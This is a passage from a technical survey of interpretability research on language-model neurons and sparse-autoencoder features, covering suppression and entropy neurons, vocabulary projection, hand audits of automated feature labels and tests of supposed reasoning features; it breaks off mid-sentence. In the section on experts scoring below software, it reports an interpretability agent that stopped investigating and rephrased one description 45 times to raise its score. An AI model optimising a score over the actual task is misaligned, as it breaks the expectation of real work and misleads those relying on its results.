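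Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, provide some support for using kurtosis as a filter. They compared neurons that earlier work had found to promote a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. However, a neuron with low kurtosis may still have a specific effect, because its output vector may mix several groups of tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method for separating these groups.

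### Neurons that suppress years

Gurnee and colleagues describe a GPT-2 neuron that lowers the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which in most text are years. Suppression neurons like this one are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, for instance just before "1970". From the weights alone, one might instead expect the neuron to be active where a year would be out of place.

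The top examples of the year neuron are therefore likely to be phrases such as "was founded in" and "the census of", with a year after each active token. Most readers would conclude that the neuron predicts years. The neuron is active where a year is likely, but it does not make a year more probable, which is what most people would take "predicts" to mean.

Intervening on one of the top examples exposes the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives years a total probability of 60% after "The treaty was signed in", and that the neuron is lowering every year's logit by 0.9. Setting the neuron's activation to zero multiplies the odds of a year by e^0.9, or about 2.5, which raises the probability to 79%, whereas under the expected reading it should fall.

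Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these suppression neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain. The model has several neurons that raise the probability of years and several that lower it, and together they may estimate that probability better than any one of them could. After "signed in", the next word might also be "Paris" or "June", and if the other neurons raise the probability of a year too much, a suppression neuron can lower it. This is a conjecture based on weights and activations, and Gurnee and colleagues did not test whether the combination improves the estimate.

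The same work describes a neuron in GPT-2 medium that could serve as the matched control. It raises the logits of the numbers from 1700 to 2050. If it is also active mainly before years, its top examples will look much like the other neuron's, but "predicts years" will be correct. Anyone using the pair as test items would first have to check that the two sets of examples are alike.

Suppression neurons are also easy to locate, because they are concentrated near the end of the model. In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starts, prediction neurons become more common after the halfway point of the layers, and the number of suppression neurons then rises sharply at the very end. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, show largely the same pattern. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applied the classification to newer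 models, including some that run a block of layers repeatedly. In most of those, prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the final block, which runs only once. Near the end of a model, a neuron's weights are a more reliable guide to its effect on the output, because few later layers remain to alter it.

### Detectors that suppress their own token

Suppression also occurs among the token detectors that Voita and colleagues counted in the first half of the OPT models. They counted a neuron as a detector if it was active at least 95% of the times its tokens appeared and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. They then projected each detector's output vector onto the vocabulary.

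Over 80% of the detectors have output vectors that point away from the tokens they detect, whereas random vectors do so about half the time. One neuron is active on "weather", promotes "patterns" and "conditions", and suppresses "weather". Another is active on "school", promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses "school".

The label "weather" correctly describes the input, and the promoted tokens are sensible continuations. But the label would mislead someone who expected a higher activation to make the model write "weather". Voita and colleagues explain the suppression by the change the residual stream must undergo at each position, from representing the current token to predicting the next one. They suggest that the detectors remove the current token along the way. If so, the suppression may have little influence on the final probability of "weather", because many layers follow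 these neurons. Measuring how much of the effect survives would require an intervention.

### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons have a large effect on the output that barely shows up in vocabulary projection. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium and called it an entropy neuron because it changes the entropy of the predictions. Training penalizes large weights, but this neuron's weights are among the largest in the model. Even so, its effect on the logits varies less from token to token than that of any other neuron. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the model's predictions generally became less certain, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same.

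The effect comes from layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation before the unembedding. An entropy neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding almost ignores. This raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else in the stream and the logits move closer together. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron halves the logits, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model is less confident but still ranks the tokens in the same order.

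Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this mechanism in GPT-2 Small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once normally and once with the normalization scale held fixed. The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons but did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, only a small fraction of the effect remained when the scale was fixed. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

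One of the six, neuron 2378 in layer 11, could make a good counterintuitive case. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the repeat, the model became much more confident, because it could copy the earlier text, and this neuron became more active. When they stopped its activation from rising above its average during the repeat, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron was making the model less sure of the continuation. If its top examples are repeated passages, as its activity suggests, a reader may well say instead that it continues repeated text. On ordinary text, it slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents a much larger loss when the model is confidently wrong.

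Stolfo and colleagues describe another neuron for which even a correct vocabulary projection suggests the wrong conclusion. Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. A higher activation nevertheless moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, not further away as the projection suggests. This happens because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them corrects the excess.

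### One neuron with both effects

GPT-2 and OPT use an older type of neuron, whose activation is positive or close to zero. Llama, OLMo and Gemma use gated neurons, which have two input vectors. In Llama and OLMo the activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the normalized residual stream and Swish(v) = v / (1 + e⁻ᵛ). Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, never below about −0.28. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then suppresses the tokens at the top of its vocabulary projection and promotes those at the bottom.

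Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified the neurons of 12 such models by comparing these vectors with the output vector. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, and treated values between −0.5 and 0.5 as unrelated. An enrichment neuron has an output similar to w_in and typically adds more of what it detects, while a depletion neuron has an output opposite to w_in and typically removes what it detects. Either type is called "conditional" if w_gate is unrelated to the output and acts as a separate condition. A neuron whose w_in is unrelated to the output is classed as "proportional change" if w_gate is related to the output and as "orthogonal output" if it is not.

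Conditional enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers of all 12 models, and the last few layers tend towards depletion. In GPT-2, by contrast, neurons with opposite input and output vectors are mostly in early layers. The older results on suppression may therefore not carry over to gated models layer by layer. For each class, Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron from the last layers of OLMo-7B:

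| Class | Neuron (layer.number) | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 28.4737 | Promotes "review" where "review" is already likely |
| Conditional enrichment | 28.9766 | Promotes "well" where it is already likely, as after "Oh" |
| Depletion | 31.9634 | Suppresses "again" in most contexts and promotes it in some |
| Conditional depletion | 29.10900 | Promotes "these" where words like "nowadays" are likely and "these" is not |
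| Proportional change | 30.10972 | Promotes "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if positive |
| Orthogonal output | 29.4180 | Promotes "there" in contexts such as "here or" |

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that sorts a neuron's examples by the signs of the two factors whose product is its activation. The paper applies the tool to the "again" neuron, whose output vector corresponds to "again", using 20 million tokens of text. In 67.7% of cases, the gate is positive and the other factor is negative, so the activation is negative and the neuron suppresses "again". The strongest of these examples usually come before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". This neuron is much harder to describe than the "review" neuron, for which the obvious reading is right and the top examples come before "review" or similar words.

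In another 17.34% of cases both factors are negative, so the activation is positive and the neuron promotes "again". The strongest of these cases, such as "once" in "once again", do fit "again". But Swish keeps their activations small, so a tool that lists only the largest positive and negative activations would omit them. The largest positive activations, such as those on "door" and the end of "volcanoes", occur when both factors are positive, and they show no pattern.

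The neuron suppresses "again" in these adverb contexts, but an explainer given the adverbs and a vocabulary projection headed by "again" could easily write "predicts adverbs such as *again* and *instead*". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the suppression keeps "again" from displacing the similar words that belong there. However, they chose neurons with especially clear projections and left ablation (removing a neuron's contribution and measuring what changes) to future work. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports that a later study found "weakening" neurons (formerly called "depletion" neurons) have a strong effect when their gate is negative. The small activations behind "once again" may therefore matter more than their size suggests.

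### Descriptions written from the output

An explainer can also use a feature's effects on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about bidding and competition but promotes the word "war". A reader would need both facts to see that the feature covers phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war".

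They compared three sources of evidence for the explainer, GPT-4o mini. The first was the top examples. The second was the vocabulary projection, given as the 50 most promoted and the 50 most suppressed tokens. The third, which they call TokenChange, was the set of tokens whose logits changed most when they amplified the feature while the model processed 32 random texts. They applied these methods to 8,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and to 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct.

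The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature was more active on the first five. In the output test, the researchers had the model write texts with the feature's activation forced to extreme values, then did the same for two random features. The description passed if a judge matched it to the right set of texts, so guessing would give a 33.3% pass rate. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, written as input/output.

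| Features | Top examples | Vocabulary projection | TokenChange | All three descriptions joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 SAE, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2 SAE, MLP | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1 SAE, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

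The problem is clearest for the neurons, where descriptions from top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time but did barely better than guessing on the output test. Evidence from the output side helped, but not everywhere. For the Llama SAE features, vocabulary projection did worse than top examples on the output test, and TokenChange did about the same. A hand check of 100 Gemma features found 13 whose description from examples had no clear relation to the one from projection.

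The output test can show that a feature is related to years, but it can't reliably distinguish promotion from suppression. Gur-Arieh and colleagues forced each feature to two positive and two negative values and put all the resulting texts in one set. With the year neuron at a strongly negative value, the model would probably write many years, and a judge could match those texts to "predicts years" even though the neuron suppresses them.

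### Where vocabulary projection fails

A clear list of tokens can also describe what a feature detects without predicting its effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores based on the top 20 tokens in its vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens after the neutral words "In my experience,".

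Two features in Gemma-2 project to equally convincing lists of tokens, and only amplifying them shows how their effects on the output differ. The list for a feature in layer 8 is headed by variants of "primary". This feature has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Moderate amplification had no clear effect, and strong amplification made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The list for a feature in layer 22 is headed by "hair". This feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and with the right amount of amplification, the model wrote fluently about a girl's hair.

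Arad and colleagues measured 100 features from every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2 and found that few have both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero in the first half of the network, and the pattern reverses in the last third. Gemma uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, which probably explains why the projection of an early feature can list the tokens it detects.

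In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) projected each SAE feature's encoder onto the input tokens and its decoder onto the output tokens. They called a projection "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if a few tokens dominated the scores. Llama-3.1 8B allows a cleaner comparison of the two projections because it uses separate matrices for input and output tokens. Almost none of its decoder projections were semantic in the early layers, but over 50% were in the final layer. The share of semantic encoder projections was very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third. If an early-layer feature's decoder projection isn't semantic, that may therefore mean only that the feature's role is to recognize its input.

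Liu and Deng then tested the output projections by ablation in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 100 semantic features per layer, set each to zero on the text where it was most active, and measured the change in the logit of the top token in its output projection. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

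These results show that the projections identify real effects, but not the direction of those effects, because Liu and Deng compared absolute changes. They also judged each feature by the tokens it promotes most, so a feature that suppresses years and promotes nothing in particular would probably count as non-semantic. Finding such features would require applying the same criteria to the tokens each feature suppresses most and keeping the sign of the change.

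A feature may also act on something other than tokens, such as attention. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium that makes an attention head in the next layer attend more to the first token of the text, which largely switches the head off. Liu and Deng found SAE features whose removal changes the next layer's attention far more than removing comparable features does. A list of tokens would not describe these effects, just as it does not describe a positional neuron well.

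Interventions need controls because steering often changes activations by more than ordinary text ever does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that one setting increased the size of a model's activations by 57% on average. A change that large may affect the output whatever its direction, so the experiments also included steering with random directions. The same may be true of the "primary" feature, which affected the text only at a strength that reduced the output to repetition.

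Ablation avoids extreme values, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that the result can depend on what replaces the activation. The replacement is usually zero or the feature's average. Suppose the "again" neuron has an average activation of −0.3 and slightly suppresses "again" on one token, where its activation is −0.1. Setting the activation to zero makes "again" more likely, which correctly suggests suppression, but setting it to the average makes "again" less likely, so the neuron seems to have been promoting the word.

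## Hand audits of sampled features

Most of the features described so far came from researchers who chose clear examples or were studying something else, so they give little idea of how often the obvious reading is wrong. Hand audits, in which people judge each feature in a batch, give a rough idea.

### Patterns that change with the corpus

The best-known early audit checked the patterns that people saw in top examples, since it had no written descriptions to check. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older language model that can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They called each number a neuron, although it is a coordinate of the model's final layer, not a unit inside an MLP.

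In a set of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these corpora would have found a clear interpretation of the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

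To find out how common this was, the researchers used four corpora totaling 624,712 sentences: the Quora questions, two sets from Wikipedia and one from novels. Annotators looked at the top ten sentences for a neuron in one corpus and noted any property that several sentences shared. They did the same for random directions (random mixtures of the 768 numbers) and for sentences picked at random. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each set of ten.

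| Sentences shown | Number annotated | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. This average probably comes from few neurons, because the counts for each corpus add up to only 25, which suggests that the annotators did not see every neuron in every corpus. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the model uses that neuron for anything in particular.

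Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. The first is the corpora. A simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from using the 768 numbers. Each corpus therefore occupies its own region of the space, and the top sentences from two regions may have nothing in common.

This explains why the patterns differ. The researchers attribute the existence of patterns to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to include several neighbors, which resemble one another whether or not the direction means anything. The annotators were the third source. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some of the patterns may have depended on who was annotating.

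Some directions have a stable meaning. The researchers tested whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth of a neuron's values to the highest. Within a single corpus, this held for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It held in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs, but that would almost never happen by chance.

SAE features should suffer less from this problem, since they are zero on most text, whereas every BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence. The study also did not establish what neuron 221 does, so the three readings cannot be checked against its actual function. The study's practical lesson is that a second corpus is an easy source of inputs that distinguish between competing readings.

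A milder version of the illusion does occur in SAEs, where a feature's strongest activating examples look more coherent than the rest. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a test in which people had to spot the text that did not belong among texts that activate a feature. Over 56 features, they were right 65% of the time on average, but 78% when the activating texts came from the strongest activations.

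### Fifty features of one autoencoder

In a 2026 post on LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne audited the descriptions produced by Delphi, EleutherAI's software for explaining features and scoring the explanations. They took the first 50 of about 16,000 features in an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and obtained a human description of each for comparison. To pass, a Delphi description had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, survive edge cases, have clear limits and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 (38%) failed:

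- Seven were too broad or too narrow, which the post calls a lack of sensitivity.
- Seven described the inputs of a feature that appeared to be output-centric.
- Two were factually wrong.
- Three were unclear or far too long.

The 38% includes descriptions that were unclear or factually wrong, so it doesn't estimate how many features are counterintuitive. One unclear description used 89 words for a pattern that was simply "temporal information in formal event announcements". It was badly written, but it didn't misread the feature. The factual errors are also doubtful examples of counterintuitive features. Delphi described feature 36 as detecting short substrings, when it is active on tokens ending in "u", and attributed feature 6 to the preposition "on", when it responds to nouns connected with television. A person looking at the examples for feature 6 would probably have thought of television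 immediately, which is the correct reading.

The seven output-centric features are better candidates for counterintuitive cases. Delphi does not use the tokens a feature promotes, so it could not detect features of this kind. The seven make up 14% of the 50 sampled features, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 26%. They may not all qualify, because a correct description of a feature's inputs makes it a counterintuitive case only if the description leads readers to predict the wrong effect on the output. The post does not report a test of this for each feature.

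The 14% may also be higher than is typical for SAEs, because layer 20 is in the last third of Gemma-2-2B, where Arad and colleagues found that features tend to have the clearest effects on the output. The first 50 features may well be typical of that SAE even though they are not a random sample, because the numbering of SAE features is arbitrary.

Some of the descriptions that were too broad or too narrow may also misread the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent later found that feature 20 depends on paragraph breaks, which Delphi had missed. They blame such failures on explainers that rely on top examples, and they cite earlier work as showing that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

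In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied features from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activate it, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with a high interpretability score, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The true share could be higher, because they had already excluded 79% of the sampled features, either for being active too rarely or for not responding to cropped excerpts.

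Tian and colleagues also checked whether the problem lay in the new texts. People compared each text with examples that activate the feature, without knowing whether the text itself did. They rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. So for these features, what people think the examples have in common does not match what the feature responds to.

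### Experts who scored below the software

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could test a description on new texts, look at weaker activations and steer the model. They compared it with Delphi on 27 features, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write and score the descriptions. Interpretability researchers also described the same features, using Neuronpedia's tools for testing prompts and steering. The comparison used detection, fuzzing and an embedding score. The embedding score compares numerical representations of the texts to measure whether a description is closer in meaning to active excerpts than to inactive ones, so no language model has to apply the description.

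| Measure | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's summary compares the experts' 58% in detection with the other two averages, which exaggerates the gap. The experts still did worst on every measure.

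Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that many SAE features mix several patterns or have arbitrary gaps, so no short description can predict their activity well, however carefully someone investigates. They point out that the best available score falls as a feature's activity spreads over more tokens. The score averaged 91.6% for five features whose most common token accounted for at least half of the total activation, and 76.7% for five features in which no token accounted for as much as a tenth.

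A ceiling could explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, but not why the experts scored so far below both, because all three described the same features. On feature 1, Delphi's description was the phrase "so far", and it scored 97.5% in detection. The expert's description covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Every text that fits Delphi's description also fits the expert's, and the two extra phrases are uncommon, so a scorer that applied both descriptions correctly should have given them similar scores.

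Feature 11 is more relevant to counterintuitive cases. The expert wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications, which is a claim about the feature's effect. This explanation scored 55% in detection, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the inputs. A correct description of the output helps in detection only if the scorer can infer from it which texts come before such a word.

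These cases suggest instead that the scorer gives higher scores to the expected reading. A short phrase naming what the active excerpts are visibly about is easy to apply, and the test seldom contains texts on which such a phrase fails. The embedding scores fit this explanation, because they are the only measure that doesn't require a language model to apply the description, and on them the experts were only 1.6 points behind. The agent's behavior fits it too. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its descriptions came to resemble Delphi's, which scored better. It rarely used steering, since the results did not raise its score. On feature 7, it stopped investigating and rephrased its description 45 times, trying to gain 2%. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

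The post notes that the scorer penalizes careful descriptions, so its argument for a ceiling is similar to this alternative, and both may be partly right. Some of the expert descriptions may also be wrong. The expert's description of feature 7, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, held up in manual tests but scored 30.5% in detection. Random answers would score about 50%, so either the scorer interpreted the description in a way that reversed its answers, or the description is false. Nobody outside the project checked which explanation is correct.

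Testing inputs on which the two descriptions predict different activations would settle some of this. For example, if feature 1 is active on "to date" in a sentence without "so far", the expert's description is right about something that Delphi's leaves out, regardless of their scores.

### Labels for a whole autoencoder

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to cover an entire SAE rather than just fifty features. The SAE, for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, has 16,384 features. Each feature came with descriptions by three language models and 20 examples from across its activation range. In their visual tool, an expert labels some features by hand, and a classifier learns from those labels to fill in the rest. Three experts each spent about two hours on the task. In the table, the first number is the expert's own count and the second is the total after the classifier had finished.

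| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The descriptions capture the pattern in the examples | 41 / 8,403 | 40 / 7,567 | 61 / 7,319 |
| Noisy Activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 16 / 7,123 | 20 / 7,369 | 25 / 7,613 |
| Missed Syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | 3 / 70 | 6 / 1,187 | 4 / 820 |
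| Missed Context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 2 / 731 | 3 / 243 | 2 / 590 |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept with no clear boundary | 26 / 57 | 16 / 18 | 14 / 42 |

Missed Syntax is the category closest to the features that track layout or spelling. Its totals range from 70 to 1,187, but they can't show how common the category is because each is based on six or fewer hand labels. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, later relabeled the 233 features that at least one expert had finished, and put 16 of them (7%) under Missed Syntax. The tool had picked those features because they were typical of a group or hard to classify, so the 7% does not apply to the SAE as a whole.

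On the relabeled set, the classifier was much less accurate than the experts. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The audit is more reliable about which problem is most common, because all three experts found far more features with no coherent pattern than features whose pattern the descriptions had missed.

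Feature 13143 is active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature, 13256. The obvious description, "words beginning with *sta*", would therefore wrongly include "state", one of the most common such words. The examples for feature 13143 cannot reveal this exception because they contain only words on which the feature is active. The expert who found the pair noticed the exception by reading the two features side by side. The expert labeled the pair Incoherent Splitting rather than Missed Syntax because the descriptions fitted the examples of each feature.

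Missed Syntax has a similar limitation, because it applies only when an expert sees a surface pattern in the examples that the descriptions leave out. For the invented feature that is active after line breaks and whose top examples are all ingredients, an expert who noticed the line breaks would choose Missed Syntax, but one who noticed only the ingredients would choose Well-Explained. The second outcome is a real risk, since one of the three experts remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. The same expert wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature responded, which the tool did not allow.

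The order of reading also affected the experts' judgments. One expert read the models' descriptions before the examples and later reversed three judgments. For feature 10361, this expert looked for the idea "missing", found few matches and marked the description as inadequate. On a closer look, the expert saw that the examples did express absence, but in different words, such as "citation omitted". The two experts who looked at the examples first showed no such effect.

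### Errors in the answer key

An audit can also start from an explainer's apparent failures. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compares its explainers' descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B features with reference labels from Neuronpedia. GPT-4.1-mini rates how similar each pair is from 0 to 1. The researchers examined by hand 100 descriptions that scored 0.

In 43.5% of these cases, the problem was a vague or plainly wrong reference label. In another 11%, the judge had rejected a description that differed only slightly from the label. The explainer was at fault in the rest. In 18% of cases, it had very little evidence to work from because the feature was active on fewer than one token in 100,000. In the other 27% or so, it made errors on features that were active more often.

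One faulty label belongs to a feature that activates on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The reference label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts" and scored 0. Across the held-out features, the explainer's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the reference labels did, with an average correlation of 0.451 against 0.433.

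The judge is a smaller problem. When a person and the judge each compared the same 100 pairs of descriptions, they gave the same verdict on 64 and preferred opposite descriptions on only 3.

These results show that an existing label can't be treated as the feature's actual function in counterintuitive cases. If the label gives the expected reading, an explainer that finds the feature's real function will score 0, while one that repeats the expected reading will score 1 and an audit of the zeros will miss it. The 43.5% is therefore a share of the visible disagreements. It does not measure how many labels are wrong, and it leaves out errors that the label and the explainer share.

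### The auditor's own reading

An auditor can miss the same cases. If a share p of features is counterintuitive and an auditor notices a share r of those, the audit will identify about pr of the sampled features as counterintuitive. With p at 10% and r at 20%, an audit of 50 features would find one on average, and the researchers might conclude that such features are rare. An auditor who reads only top examples will have an r close to zero, because the top examples of a counterintuitive feature fit the wrong description.

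The tests auditors could run matter as much as the number of features they covered. The experts using DECODE had only fixed examples, and the error analysis judged labels by how well they fitted the examples, so both would tend to miss counterintuitive cases. The experts in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison could try new prompts and steer the model, so their 27 descriptions are better evidence of what features do than the thousands of labels from the classifier.

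Small samples add further uncertainty. If 2% of features were counterintuitive, even an auditor who never missed one would find none in 36% of random samples of 50. The yield of an audit also determines how many features someone must screen to build a collection, so an error in the yield leads to a wrong estimate of the work the whole project requires.

Audits are better at revealing kinds of error than at counting errors. The agent happened upon the dependence on paragraph breaks, and experts happened upon the exception for "state" and the feature that anticipates applications. To count counterintuitive cases, an audit would have to give two groups the jobs that these studies mostly gave to the same person. The first group would write down what each feature's top examples suggest. The second would establish by experiment what each feature does, without seeing the first group's readings.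 A feature would count as counterintuitive if the first group agreed on a reading and the second group found something else.

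## Experiments that try to break the obvious reading

Researchers can show that the expected reading of a feature is wrong by writing inputs that distinguish it from other readings, rather than waiting to find such inputs in a corpus. The largest set of experiments described here tested features that seemed to represent reasoning.

### Choosing the candidates

Many language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Several groups have searched for the SAE features behind this working by comparing each feature's activity on chains of thought with its activity on other text. They label features that are much more active on chains of thought "reasoning features". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels are right in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

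They took chains of thought from two collections, one of 1,000 hard mathematics problems and one of about 6,000 questions on many subjects. The comparison text came from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. From each source they sampled 1,000 passages of at most 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

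If a feature averages 18 on reasoning and 10 on other text, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.8. Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest d as candidates, and did this for 22 configurations. The 14 main configurations paired each of seven combinations of model and layer with each of the two collections. These combinations came from two Gemma 3 models and a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Six more configurations covered three older models, and the last two used other ways of ranking the features.

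This contrast is loose, because mathematical working differs from web text in subject, vocabulary and style as well as in reasoning. The two collections also produced quite different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one collection were also in the top 100 for the other. If most candidates tracked reasoning in general, the lists would probably overlap much more.

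### Putting the words into other text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into passages from the Pile and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or adding one three-token phrase. Each comparison used 500 passages with the insertions and 500 without, and they categorized the feature by the largest of the eight effects.

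The table adds up the results for the 14 main configurations. Its 1,400 candidates include some features twice because the collections overlap.

| Effect of the inserted tokens | Threshold | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 44% |
| Medium | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 12% |
| Small | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 18% |
| Negligible | d below 0.2, or p of at least 0.05 | 26% |

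Ma and colleagues report that inserting tokens activated 45% to 90% of the candidates in the main configurations, counting even small effects. Across all 22 configurations, the range runs from 43%, in two configurations of the older Gemma 2 models, to 96%, under one of the other rankings. Taking the best of eight attempts favors a positive result, but with 500 passages on each side, chance alone would seldom produce a d of 0.2. The bigger issue is that a feature with a small effect, such as a d of 0.2, may respond a little to the tokens and a great deal to something else. If one counts only medium and large effects, the range for the main configurations falls to between 29% and 75%.

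In some configurations, the inserted tokens had more effect than reasoning did. For layer 27 of the smaller Gemma 3 model, the candidates had an average d of 0.89 between mathematical working and other text, but 1.47 between other text with and without the tokens. Even in the main configuration with the fewest token-sensitive candidates, inserting the tokens raised the average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on real reasoning. The corresponding medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so the averages are probably close largely because of a few features with very large activations.

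Putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of the features in that configuration. Starting a passage with three unrelated tokens makes it odd, and the oddness itself might raise some activations. The experiment compared altered passages only with unaltered ones. Adding a condition with random tokens would show how much of the rise comes from the particular words.

### Why an SAE might favor a cue

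Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features that follow words. SAE training rewards an accurate reconstruction of the model's activations and penalizes the use of many features. Suppose the activations on reasoning text have two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always lies in the same direction. The other is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over many directions. Suppose also that the SAE has one feature per direction, and that the penalty is λ times the sum of the features' absolute values. The best value for feature i is then

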